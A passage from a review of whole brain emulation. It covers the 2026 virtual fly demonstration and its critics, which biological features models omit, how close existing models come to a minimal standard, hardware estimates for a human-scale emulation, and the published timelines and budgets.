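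The model also does not describe one particular fly. The team built a template by sampling many repeats of the same circuit in the connectome, then applied it across the visual field. This makes sense for an eye made of nearly identical units, but it discards any differences between them. An emulation of an individual would have to keep those differences wherever they affect behaviour.

### The fly "upload" of March 2026

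In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, groomed itself and ate pieces of banana. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. The caption was "simultaneous brain emulation", according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, who had taken part in the Foresight workshops, called the result "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The posts drew millions of views.

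A more modest account followed in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which includes Shiu, had joined three published components: his brain model, Lappalainen's vision model, and a simulated fly body called NeuroMechFly with 87 joints. The system works in a loop that exchanges information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds:

1. Contact with virtual food or dust activates the matching taste or touch neurons in the brain model.
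2. Activity spreads through the network.
3. The program reads the firing of a few neurons that control behaviour. Two of them steer, another sets the forward speed, and a motor neuron in the proboscis triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body, which their developers had trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

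A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, and they act in groups. Eon chose by hand how strongly each of its few control neurons should affect the body. The company compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which an observer can learn much about what the car will do without a model of the engine. It described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it had little influence on behaviour. Eon warns that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

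Critics concentrated on how little the brain model had to do. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that the brain model only switches on routines that the body already contains. A controller that can balance and walk will turn even noise into steps, so a viewer cannot tell a good brain model from a bad one. The environment also hides errors, because it may offer only one sensible action at a time. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

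Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a simulated fly body to a model of the connectome of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, and trained the combination to walk. The researchers randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, left the worm's wiring unchanged, and trained a separate artificial network to convert the worm's motor activity into leg commands. The simulated fly walked realistically. A randomly connected network could have worked equally well in place of the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the separate network.

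To build the sphinx, Brunton's team trained a decoder to turn whatever the worm's neurons did into walking, whereas Eon assigned particular neurons to functions that earlier experiments had established. With scrambled connections, Eon's fly could probably still walk, but it might no longer groom when dusty or feed when it touched sugar. That would mean the brain model chooses the action but does not carry it out. Eon could settle this by running the demonstration with scrambled wiring and publishing the comparison.

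Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might make the body walk, and that Eon had not published enough detail to judge whether its model was better than a random one. Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He agreed that the model was not a complete copy of a fly, and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the adult fly's complete connectome as the structure of a network and trained it to move a simulated body. It outperformed networks with rewired or random connections, which is some evidence that the fly's wiring helps control a fly's body. But the comparison only measures how well the networks move, so the trained network could still use the wiring in a way that no fly does.

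### What a model can leave out

All these models leave out most of the brain's chemistry and every cell that is not a neuron. Several speakers at the 2023 workshop thought this was a mistake. Renaud Jolivet argued that glia make up 80% of the cells in the cortex, contribute to computation and change their structure over time. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, he also conceded that researchers have no computational models of glia and do not understand what they compute. Modellers who accept his objection would therefore not know which equations to add. The proportion of glia is weak evidence by itself that they contribute to computation, since they could be numerous because they feed and insulate neurons.

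Barry Bentley objected that if synapses connect only about 1% of the roundworm neurons whose activity is correlated, models that contain only synapses must miss a great deal. But two neurons' activity can be correlated because a third neuron drives both, or because a chain of synapses links them, so correlation without a direct synapse does not show that a signal travelled outside the wiring.

Better evidence comes from Randi and colleagues' stimulation of single worm neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that many of the rapid effects depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets from which neurons release neuropeptides. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Some peptides act over hours, but at least one can trigger a response within seconds. No model of the worm includes these peptides.

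Mitya Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation questioned the neuron model and proposed treating neurons as controllers. An integrate-and-fire neuron passes on a signal when its input is large enough. A controller, such as a thermostat, acts to bring something to a desired state and adjusts its next action according to the result. If neurons work this way, a cell's behaviour depends on how its own spikes affect the inputs it later receives. Experimenters who inject current into an isolated cell and fit an equation to its response would then be measuring it without this feedback. Modellers would also have to find out what each neuron controls, which the wiring map does not show.

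Unlike Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues decline to rank the candidates and call the matter "a strictly empirical question". They recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, starting with the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fly. Modellers could then build a detailed model, remove one feature at a time, and see which removals make its predictions worse.

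BAAIWorm's developers tested on a small scale which features their worm model depends on. When they removed the neurons' branches, or the synapses and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), the model's overall activity broke down and it could no longer move forward properly. Such tests cannot show whether a real worm depends on something the model never included, so the method needs a model that starts with nearly every feature. The worm is the only animal for which that looks feasible, and its unusual nervous system makes it a poor guide to mammals.

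### Why models with fixed synapses cannot learn

Animals learn partly by changing their synapses, a process called plasticity. In a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change depends on the order in which two connected neurons fire. If the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving one, and so may have helped cause its spike, the synapse gets stronger by an amount A × e^(−Δt/τ). If it fires afterwards, the synapse gets weaker by a similar formula. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a spike that arrives 5 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires strengthens the synapse by about 0.8%, and one that arrives 50 milliseconds before strengthens it by less than 0.1%.

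Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a system's state x from the rule f that updates it. In a model without plasticity, synaptic strengths are fixed and belong to f. An experience can change the voltages and the pattern of firing, but once these settle, the model is exactly as it was before. Some networks can remember something for a while by keeping activity circulating, but the memory is lost when the activity stops. With plasticity, the strengths become part of x, so an experience can leave a lasting trace.

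Even a model of a roundworm needs synapses that change with experience, because the worm learns to approach smells it has met with food and to avoid those it associates with harm. A model with fixed synapses would respond to a smell the same way however often the smell had preceded something harmful. If its synaptic strengths were right, it could reproduce the responses of a worm trained before scanning, but it could not be trained any further.

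Plasticity makes a wiring map harder to turn into a working model because the map is a single snapshot. It may show how strong the synapses were when the animal died, but it cannot show how they would have changed afterward. Researchers have to measure the learning rules in living tissue, and different types of synapse may follow different rules. Synapses also appear and disappear, so a full model would need rules for growth and pruning.

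It is still unclear how much of a map must be exact to preserve a memory. The Carboncopies Foundation's home page summarises two relevant experiments from 2026. In one, a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, yet the memories survived. In the other, researchers blocked protein production after learning, which kept the synapses between memory cells from strengthening, and the memory faded. Together they suggest that some synapses hold a memory while many others are dispensable, but nobody can yet tell from a map which ones matter. The Aspirational Neuroscience programme, which Carboncopies runs with the Brain Preservation Foundation, offers $100,000 to the first team that reads a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. As of November 2025, nobody had claimed the prize, and the panel at the programme's meeting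 was still debating what "non-trivial" should mean.

### Which models come close to a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven features: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons, cell types, plasticity, neuron model, neuromodulation and time resolution. Their "minimal brain emulation" has to reach a set level on five of them:

- it includes approximately all the brain's neurons;
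- an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains it;
- it represents different types of cell;
- its neurons are at least point neurons, such as integrate-and-fire units;
- it runs on the timescale of spikes.

The minimum standard does not require plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model could qualify as an emulation without being able to learn or to distinguish hunger from satiety. This keeps the standard achievable for emulations of small animals, but it falls well short of what anyone hoping to preserve a person would want. No existing model clearly meets even this standard.

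| Model | Neurons covered | Source of the wiring | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm: BAAIWorm | 136 of 300 | real map, with fitted synapses | less than half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva: eye-movement model | one circuit | real map of part of the brain | most of the brain |
| Fruit fly: Shiu's model | more than 125,000 of about 140,000 | real map | little difference between cell types |
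| Mouse: detailed cortical circuits | part of the cortex | inferred by algorithm | most of the brain and the real wiring |

BAAIWorm has the most detailed neurons of the four and a working body with 96 muscles. It can follow a chemical trail with the zigzag movement of a real worm. The correlations between its neurons also resemble those in calcium recordings, but the modellers had tuned the synapses to reproduce observed activity, so the match is a weaker test than predicting something new.

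The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, supplied BAAIWorm's cell shapes and body. OpenWorm's own model can crawl, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body, and many of its ion channel properties come from other species. The neural networks that Simeon and colleagues trained on worm recordings contain no wiring map, so they count as simulations.

Zebrafish modellers still lack a finished wiring diagram, so they build models of single circuits. One model, which uses real wiring, accurately predicts the activity that keeps the fish's eyes steady. Other modellers put a model in a simulated body and reproduce how a larva swims along with a moving background.

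Modellers have built detailed models of pieces of mouse cortex, using an algorithm to infer the connections from partial data. The MICrONS team has also made a "digital twin" of the tissue it recorded, which predicts the tissue's responses to new images. Both are useful for studying the cortex, but neither comes close to modelling a whole brain.

Shiu's fly model comes closest to the minimum. The report's threshold is 90% of the neurons in the fly's brain. A count of 125,000 would be 89%, but Eon Systems puts the current model at about 140,000, which would pass. The model's main weakness is its treatment of cell types. The wiring distinguishes thousands of types, but every neuron follows the same simple equation, and the model ignores the differences in ion channels that make real types behave differently. Shiu co-wrote the report, but its criteria don't seem to favour his model.

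Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum does not make a model faithful, and Brunton's sphinx shows why. Its brain has all 302 of the worm's neurons and their real connections, so it meets the coverage and wiring requirements better than BAAIWorm does, but its activity means nothing. Testing for faithfulness requires comparing how the model and the animal respond to interference. Part of that test already exists for the worm, because modellers could check a model's predictions against the effects that Randi and colleagues measured. Current worm models would probably fail wherever the signal travels by neuropeptide, and the size of the error would give a first estimate of how much the missing chemistry matters.

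## Computing power: why it is no longer ranked first

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked computing power among the main obstacles in 2008, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues put the shortage of data first. The clearest evidence for this comes from small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a roundworm's or a fly's brain fits on a single modern graphics processor (GPU). Nobody has a validated emulation of either animal, so something other than computing power is holding those models back.

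Emulating a mammal's brain is still demanding for current hardware, but Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that raw arithmetic speed is no longer the main difficulty. Memory capacity and the speed of data transfer between chips are tighter limits. This conclusion depends on how detailed the emulation must be. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations a second, and the range will stay that wide until researchers learn which details an emulation needs.

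### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing load of simulating two models of the human brain. The simplified model has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that pass on a brief pulse of current after each spike. The detailed model has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses whose supply of neurotransmitter runs down with use and then recovers. Neither model includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term changes in synaptic strength, so neither could form lasting memories.

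The cost of the synapses in the detailed model is a simple product:

operations per second = synapses × time steps per second × operations per update

The LessWrong essay on emulation and the AI transition works this out using costs from the 2025 report's data files. It assumes 170 trillion synapses. Each time step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so there are 10,000 a second, and updating one synapse takes about 8 operations:

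170 × 10¹² × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The 86 billion neurons need 345 operations each per step, which adds 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 2% of the total. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the synapses, and estimates of their number range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 67 × 10¹² general-purpose operations a second, so the detailed model would need about 200,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, comparing the load with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, which can in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations a second. But that figure is for circuits designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, as AI models do. The brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so the essay assumes that a simulation would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which are about 15 times slower.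 On that assumption, Colossus could handle only about half the load.

### Storing and fetching the synapses

Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's state from memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, the states take up 2.7 petabytes, and fetching all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take 9 million chips. The essay allows for a tenfold reduction from data that chips can reuse, but that still leaves 900,000 chips, more than four times the number needed for the arithmetic.

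This imbalance has grown for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of chips has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, and the American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, about 540 times as much. Over the same period, processing power rose about 42,000-fold.

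Most of the fetching is unnecessary, because a neuron that fires once a second sends its synapses a spike in only one time step out of 10,000. An event-driven simulator doesn't update a synapse until a spike arrives, then uses a formula to calculate how far its state has decayed. The essay estimates that each synapse needs about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second if it is updated constantly. If neurons fire once a second on average, the total for all synapses falls to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

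The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley cell changes continuously. The total therefore falls about 44-fold, and fewer than 5,000 H100s could handle it. But the chips must store every synapse whether or not it is active, so memory capacity becomes the limit. The essay estimates the state at 3 to 5 petabytes, including extra variables for long-term learning. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the state would take between 37,500 and 62,500 chips.

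The essay ends with a lower range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. It starts from 3.5 petabytes, which assumes that most values can be stored as 16-bit numbers with about three significant digits. It then reduces the total by pruning (deleting the weakest synapses).

| Case | Synapse state | Chips needed at 80 GB each | Essay's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 |
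| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

The whole range depends on event-driven updating, and the estimates below 40,000 also depend on pruning. Neither assumption is secure. By the essay's own account, published tests of event-driven speed cover only networks on a single GPU, and nobody has validated pruning in biologically detailed models. Pruning also discards parts of the wiring map when nobody can yet tell which synapses hold a memory. According to the essay, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain these calculations. The division by 80 gigabytes is easy to check, and 40,000 to 60,000 H100s seems a fairer estimate for a model that keeps all its synapses. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would reduce this to between 10,000 and 17,000.

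Emulating a mouse brain also takes more chips for memory than for arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one of these newer chips can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven. Their estimate for arithmetic is so low that they appear to have assumed event-driven synapses.

Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed for event-driven models, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 such machines to match the human brain's neuron count, but more than 1,300 to match its 170 trillion synapses.

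### Sending spikes between chips

When a model is spread over thousands of chips, most neurons connect to neurons on other chips, so spikes have to travel between chips. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, Michael Andregg argued at the 2023 workshop that estimates of the computing power needed for emulation often overlook this communication. He thought the total might be less daunting than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough, and expected requirements to fall within five to ten years. He put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second.

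If every neuron fired once a second and sent a separate 8-byte message to each of its synapses, the 170 trillion messages would amount to about 11 million gigabits a second. At that price, the equipment to carry them would cost roughly $110 million, or $1.1 billion at ten spikes a second.

Software can reduce the traffic between chips by placing closely connected neurons on the same chip and sending one message for several synapses. The brain's irregular wiring limits how much this helps. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022), which describes a simulation of 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs, calls the irregular connections a bigger challenge than the number of neurons.

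The messages are also very small. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average message of 357 bytes in a human-scale simulation. Network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The team therefore bundled spikes going in the same direction. They also used the time spikes take to travel along axons, which gave the machine an average of 76 time steps to deliver each message.

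Communication and arithmetic together limit how fast an emulation could run. At normal speed, all the chips have to finish a step and exchange spikes within 100 microseconds. By the essay's calculation, the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds per step with 20,000 chips. At ten times normal speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, so the essay's estimated maximum is about five times normal speed.

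### Human-scale simulations

Researchers have already run several simulations with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. The table includes an older one, described in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), in which an IBM supercomputer simulated 256 million cores of the company's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth cores | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q supercomputer |
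| Human-scale cerebellum, Yamazaki and colleagues | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer |
| Whole brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Whole brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer |

These runs show that computers can handle simulations of this size, but none is a model of anyone's brain. Lu and colleagues (2022) used integrate-and-fire neurons in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. They divided the brain into blocks three millimetres wide and used brain scans to set the density of neurons in each block and the probability of connections between blocks. No neuron in the model corresponds to a particular neuron in a person. The model also has fewer than a third of the synapses estimated for the human neocortex alone.

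To check the software, the team embedded a small test network in the model and compared its results with those of the same network on ordinary processors. This tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, but not whether the equations describe a brain. They tuned the model to match functional MRI signals, not the firing of single neurons.

Even with these simplifications, the model ran far slower than a living brain. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The cerebellum simulation, which also used integrate-and-fire neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time.

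Feng and colleagues doubled the number of synapses, partly by regenerating some of them when needed instead of storing them all. This is possible because their program created the wiring by a repeatable procedure. An emulation could not save memory this way, since no short formula reproduces a particular person's wiring. The simulation performed 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used.

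So far, simulations with more detailed neurons have been of smaller brains. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

### What would make computing the main obstacle again

Computing would again be the main obstacle if an emulation had to include individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron atom by atom for a useful length of time. Atom-by-atom simulations usually cover less than a microsecond, or a few microseconds on the fastest machines, but many important ion channel processes take milliseconds to seconds.

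Tracking whole molecules takes less computation but is still far too slow. The LessWrong essay cites a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, where ten seconds of activity took one supercomputer node about ten days. That is about 86,400 times slower than real time, and a human brain has trillions of spines. Molecular simulations could still help by supplying parameters for simpler models. An emulation that needed the 10³⁰ operations a second at the top of the 2008 range would require ten billion times the theoretical speed of Colossus. At a threefold improvement every two years, closing that gap would take about 42 years.

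Synapses that change constantly would also increase the computing requirements. If a synapse changes only when spikes arrive, the essay estimates that simulating learning adds about 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is little compared with what the neurons require. Some learning rules depend on the calcium concentration inside the synapse, which rises in about a millisecond and falls over the next 10 to 100. If the program has to follow the calcium between spikes, it loses much of the saving from event-driven updating. The table shows the computing requirements at different update rates, using the essay's figures of 8 operations and 16 bytes per update. The lower figures in the last column include the tenfold saving from reusing data.

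| Updates per synapse per second | Operations per second | H100s for the arithmetic | H100s to fetch the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 9,000–90,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 90,000–900,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 200,000 | 900,000–9 million |

The essay concludes that 1,000 updates a second would not change the number of chips, but it checks only the arithmetic. Fetching the data could take more chips than storing it. A program that read only the calcium value instead of the synapse's whole state might need a quarter as many, so the number of chips depends on which learning rule the brain uses.

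Fitting a model to data could require additional computing power that none of these estimates includes, and Zanichelli and colleagues say they cannot give a reliable general figure for it. Lu and colleagues did part of the fitting on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used the results to set up the full model. A thousand trial runs, each simulating one hour, would occupy an entire cluster for six weeks if the model ran in real time, but for more than seven years at the fastest speed their model reached.

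## The dates and budgets they gave

Estimates of when someone will emulate a human brain run from 2028 to about 2125. Much of the spread arises because people are predicting different things. These include a wiring map, which is only data, and a generic model, which combines data from many individuals and behaves like a typical member of the species. Another is a copy of one individual, which would also need that individual's memories and character.

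Most of the figures come from the Foresight workshops or from Schons, who gives his in the 2026 essay and, in more detail, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025). The other two come from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, in which Sandberg (2014) used a computer model to turn his own uncertainty into a range of dates, and *What are memories made of*, for which Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists in 2024.

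| Who and when | What they dated | Cost | Time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McIntyre of Nectome, 2023 | copy of a human brain | under $100 million for the scan | 5 years; 1 year for the scan | AI learns to interpret brain structure |
| Glia group, 2023 | generic model that includes glia | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years | someone works out what glia compute |
| Lo-fi mouse group, 2023 | copy of one mouse | about $10 million | – | video and audio of its life contain enough information |
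| Hi-fi group, 2024 | mouse map | $30–400 million | 2–5 years | teams try several imaging methods |
| Hi-fi group, 2024 | human brain data | billions | 5–15 years | the same |
| Comparison table, 2024 | hi-fi human emulation | $2–4 billion | about 10 years of research, 5 of construction | better imaging and a solution to the translation problem |
| Comparison table, 2024 | lo-fi mouse model | $20 million or more | 4 years | easier data collection |
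| Comparison table, 2024 | lo-fi human model | $1–2 billion | 7 years | the same |
| Lo-fi group, 2024 | "comprehensive" lo-fi human model | – | up to 20 years | larger datasets |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | faithful model of a brain with under a million neurons | low hundreds of millions of dollars | possibly within the decade | – |
| Schons, 2025 | the same | about $100 million | 3–8 years | one centralised programme |
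| Schons, 2026 | generic mouse model | about $1 billion | 2030s | success with a smaller brain |
| Schons, 2026 | generic human model | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | success with a smaller brain |
| Sandberg, 2014 | copy of a human brain | $1 million to $1 billion for computing | median 2064 | emulation is possible at all |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | emulations that behave like the original animal or person | – | medians: worm 2045, mouse 2065, human 2125 | – |

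McIntyre's estimate is the most optimistic. According to the Foresight Institute, he thought someone could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. With today's electron microscopes, the job would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, and $100 million would buy 200 of the cheapest ones. To finish in a year, he would need a scanner about a thousand times faster, and nobody has built one. He also wanted researchers to try simpler brains first, which leaves less of the five years for the human brain.

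The glia group gave the longest estimate at either workshop and was the only group to allow time for glia and for signals that bypass synapses. At the same meeting, Robin Hanson suggested that an age of brain emulations could begin in the next century.

### Where the 2024 figures disagree

The 2024 workshop's two figures for a lo-fi human model, seven years and up to 20, probably measure different things. The comparison table seems to give the length of each project separately, whereas the lo-fi group was thinking of the whole sequence, starting with a non-mammal. Adding the steps together supports this:

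| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Non-mammal | 2–4 |
| Mouse | 4 |
| Macaque monkey | 5–6 |
| Human | 7 |
| All steps in sequence | 18–21 |

With a 2024 start, the human model would be finished in 2031 if all the projects ran at the same time, and between 2042 and 2045 if they ran one after another. Rao mentions that enough funding could allow parallel development, so the seven-year figure may assume plenty of money. The groups may also have had different goals, since a first human model is easier to build than a comprehensive one. Neither explanation can be confirmed from the published account.

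The hi-fi timelines also vary. A short list in the workshop report gives ten years for a human emulation. The comparison table gives about ten years for research on imaging, data processing and translation, and another five for construction, for a total of about 15 if construction can't start until the research is done. The table of risks gives 5 to 20 years. The hi-fi group's range of 5 to 15 years is for "human data", which would still have to be turned into a working model.

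The cost estimates also differ. For a lo-fi mouse emulation, the comparison table gives at least $20 million and the group's discussion gives $5–10 million. The hi-fi human budget of $2–4 billion covers the connectome, functional data and an efficient way of running the model. Even if all of it went on the map, it would allow only two to five cents per neuron, compared with about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. The budget is also only five to ten times the group's upper estimate of $400 million for a mouse map, although the human brain is more than a thousand times larger. It is plausible only if a much cheaper imaging method succeeds. The table mentions one, Collins's plan to expand tissue before X-raying it, but he has not yet shown that it is fast enough.

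### Brains with fewer than a million neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues gave dates only for small brains, such as those of fruit flies, bees and small fish. They thought it increasingly plausible that all aspects of such a brain could be captured faithfully, "potentially within the decade", for low hundreds of millions of dollars. "Within the decade" could mean by 2030 or by about 2035. In October 2025 Schons gave his own range of three to eight years, which ends in 2033 and fits the later reading better.

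Schons broke down his budget of about $100 million as follows:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One connectome with molecular labels | $1 million |
| Recordings of 50 whole brains over three years, with experiments that switch neurons on and off | $25 million |
| Connectomes of the same animals | $50 million |
| Virtual body and some experiments on neuromodulators | $10 million |
| Further experiments on how connections grow and disappear | no estimate |
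| Further experiments on neuromodulators | no estimate |
| Computers | negligible |
| Reserve of about 20% | $15 million |

The items with figures add up to $101 million. The two without figures cover connections that grow and disappear as they do in the animal, and neuromodulators that interact. He requires both for a "biologically faithful" emulation, his stricter alternative to the 2025 report's minimum. The $100 million therefore leaves out part of the cost of meeting his definition, and the report's "low hundreds of millions" is probably the safer figure.

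The budget also assumes a steep fall in the cost of matched recordings and maps. Schons reports that the best existing example in a small vertebrate, the larval zebrafish project, has cost more than $10 million since it began in 2019. His plan allows $1.5 million per animal and would produce about 17 datasets a year. Later datasets should cost less than the first because researchers have already worked out the methods. But a fly project would have to develop some of the recording technology, because a fly's brain is harder to film than a zebrafish's.

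### A worked budget for a mouse map

Zanichelli and colleagues published a cost calculator, the Budget Guesstimator, alongside their report. The project also has a budget template for wiring maps. Schons lists its central assumptions for the mouse as a brain of 500 cubic millimetres with 70 million neurons, a five-year project, $50 million of microscopes, 1,000 H100 chips, and an employment cost of $150,000. If people need to do only minimal proofreading, he estimates $150–250 million for infrastructure and $30–90 million for each map.

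The price per map therefore depends on how many maps the project makes. The table combines the low ends of both ranges, then the high ends.

| Maps | Total cost | Cost per map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180–340 million | $180–340 million | $2.60–4.90 |
| 4 | $270–610 million | $68–153 million | $1.00–2.20 |
| 8 | $390–970 million | $49–121 million | $0.70–1.70 |

The result for one map is close to Schons's estimate of $200–300 million. He suggests that the cost per map could fall below $50 million, but that would take eight maps even at the low ends of both ranges. At the high ends, the cost per map would stay above $50 million, because each map costs $90 million before adding any share of the infrastructure cost.

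The project might not have enough microscope time to map eight mouse brains. According to Schons, new light microscopes cost $0.5–1 million each, so $50 million would buy 50 to 100 of them and provide 250 to 500 microscope-years over the project. At the speed of the expansion method LICONN, one mouse brain takes about 370 microscope-years, so the project could image about one. Eight would take six to twelve times the microscope time available. The low price therefore depends on microscopes much faster than the one LICONN used.

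Proofreading could also cost far more than in the template's best case. Proofreading a mouse brain at the speed of PATHFINDER, Google's proofreading software, would still take about 3,700 person-years. At the template's $150,000 per person-year, that would add $555 million and raise the cost of the first map to between $740 million and $900 million. Schons's central estimate therefore assumes either much cheaper labour or software better than any yet tested on a large volume.

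Schons's figures also vary between passages. Early in his 2026 essay, he writes that three recent advances have opened a path to mapping the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, but he later puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. According to his 2025 guide, leading people behind E11 Bio's barcoding suggested that three years and $150 million might be enough for several maps, while his own budget for them is $300–500 million. All these sums are far below Wellcome's 2023 estimate, which put proofreading alone at $7–21 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that proofreading will become cheap.

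An article from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, gives a more cautious timeline. It reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to map the mouse brain as they did the fly brain, which took six years to map.

### Schons's dates for mouse and human models

Schons's optimistic estimate is that a convincing mouse emulation would come in the mid-2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. His conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse, to between the mid-2040s and the mid-2050s, and 20 to 50 years for the human, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher.

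He expects these models to be generic, because nobody will be able to collect enough data from one animal. Researchers will have to combine data from many, so the result will not have any individual's memories. The late 2040s date is therefore for a step that comes before preserving a particular person.

The mouse date depends on predicting how neurons behave from their structure, because Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain may take another 20 to 50 years. He proposes training software on blocks of tissue that researchers have recorded and mapped, much as speech recognition software learns from audio paired with transcripts. The software would then predict activity in unrecorded parts of the brain. He cites an experiment by Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. But he calls the approach speculative and writes that it "might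 fail entirely".

Schons estimates that testing whether the approach works would take two to ten years and $50–100 million. In October 2025 he knew of no such project under way. If one began in 2026 and needed the full ten years, it would finish in 2036, after his optimistic date for the mouse model. The model could still meet that date if the study succeeds quickly, or if the mouse project starts before the result is known. If the approach fails, the mouse model may have to wait for whole-brain recording, between 2045 and 2075 by his figures.

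He estimates the human date from the mouse date by extrapolating falling costs. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so the cost per neuron would have to fall a thousandfold for a human project to cost the same. That would take 20 years if costs halve every two years, but could take less than ten if they fall as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did. If a human project could spend 30 times as much as the mouse project, the cost per neuron would have to fall only about 33-fold, which takes ten years at the slower rate. A mouse date in the mid-2030s therefore leads to a human date in the late 2040s without very optimistic assumptions about cost.

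Schons also acknowledges that researchers can take shortcuts with mice that do not transfer to people. They can give mice genes for fluorescent sensors, put electrodes throughout their brains and kill them at a chosen moment. At today's equipment costs, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, so his budget of "tens of billions" for the whole emulation already assumes that mapping becomes much cheaper.

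He doubts that AI will speed this up as much as some readers expect. Emulation involves dozens of steps that have to happen in order, and chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take, including fixing, staining and swelling tissue.

### How Sandberg's model arrived at 2064

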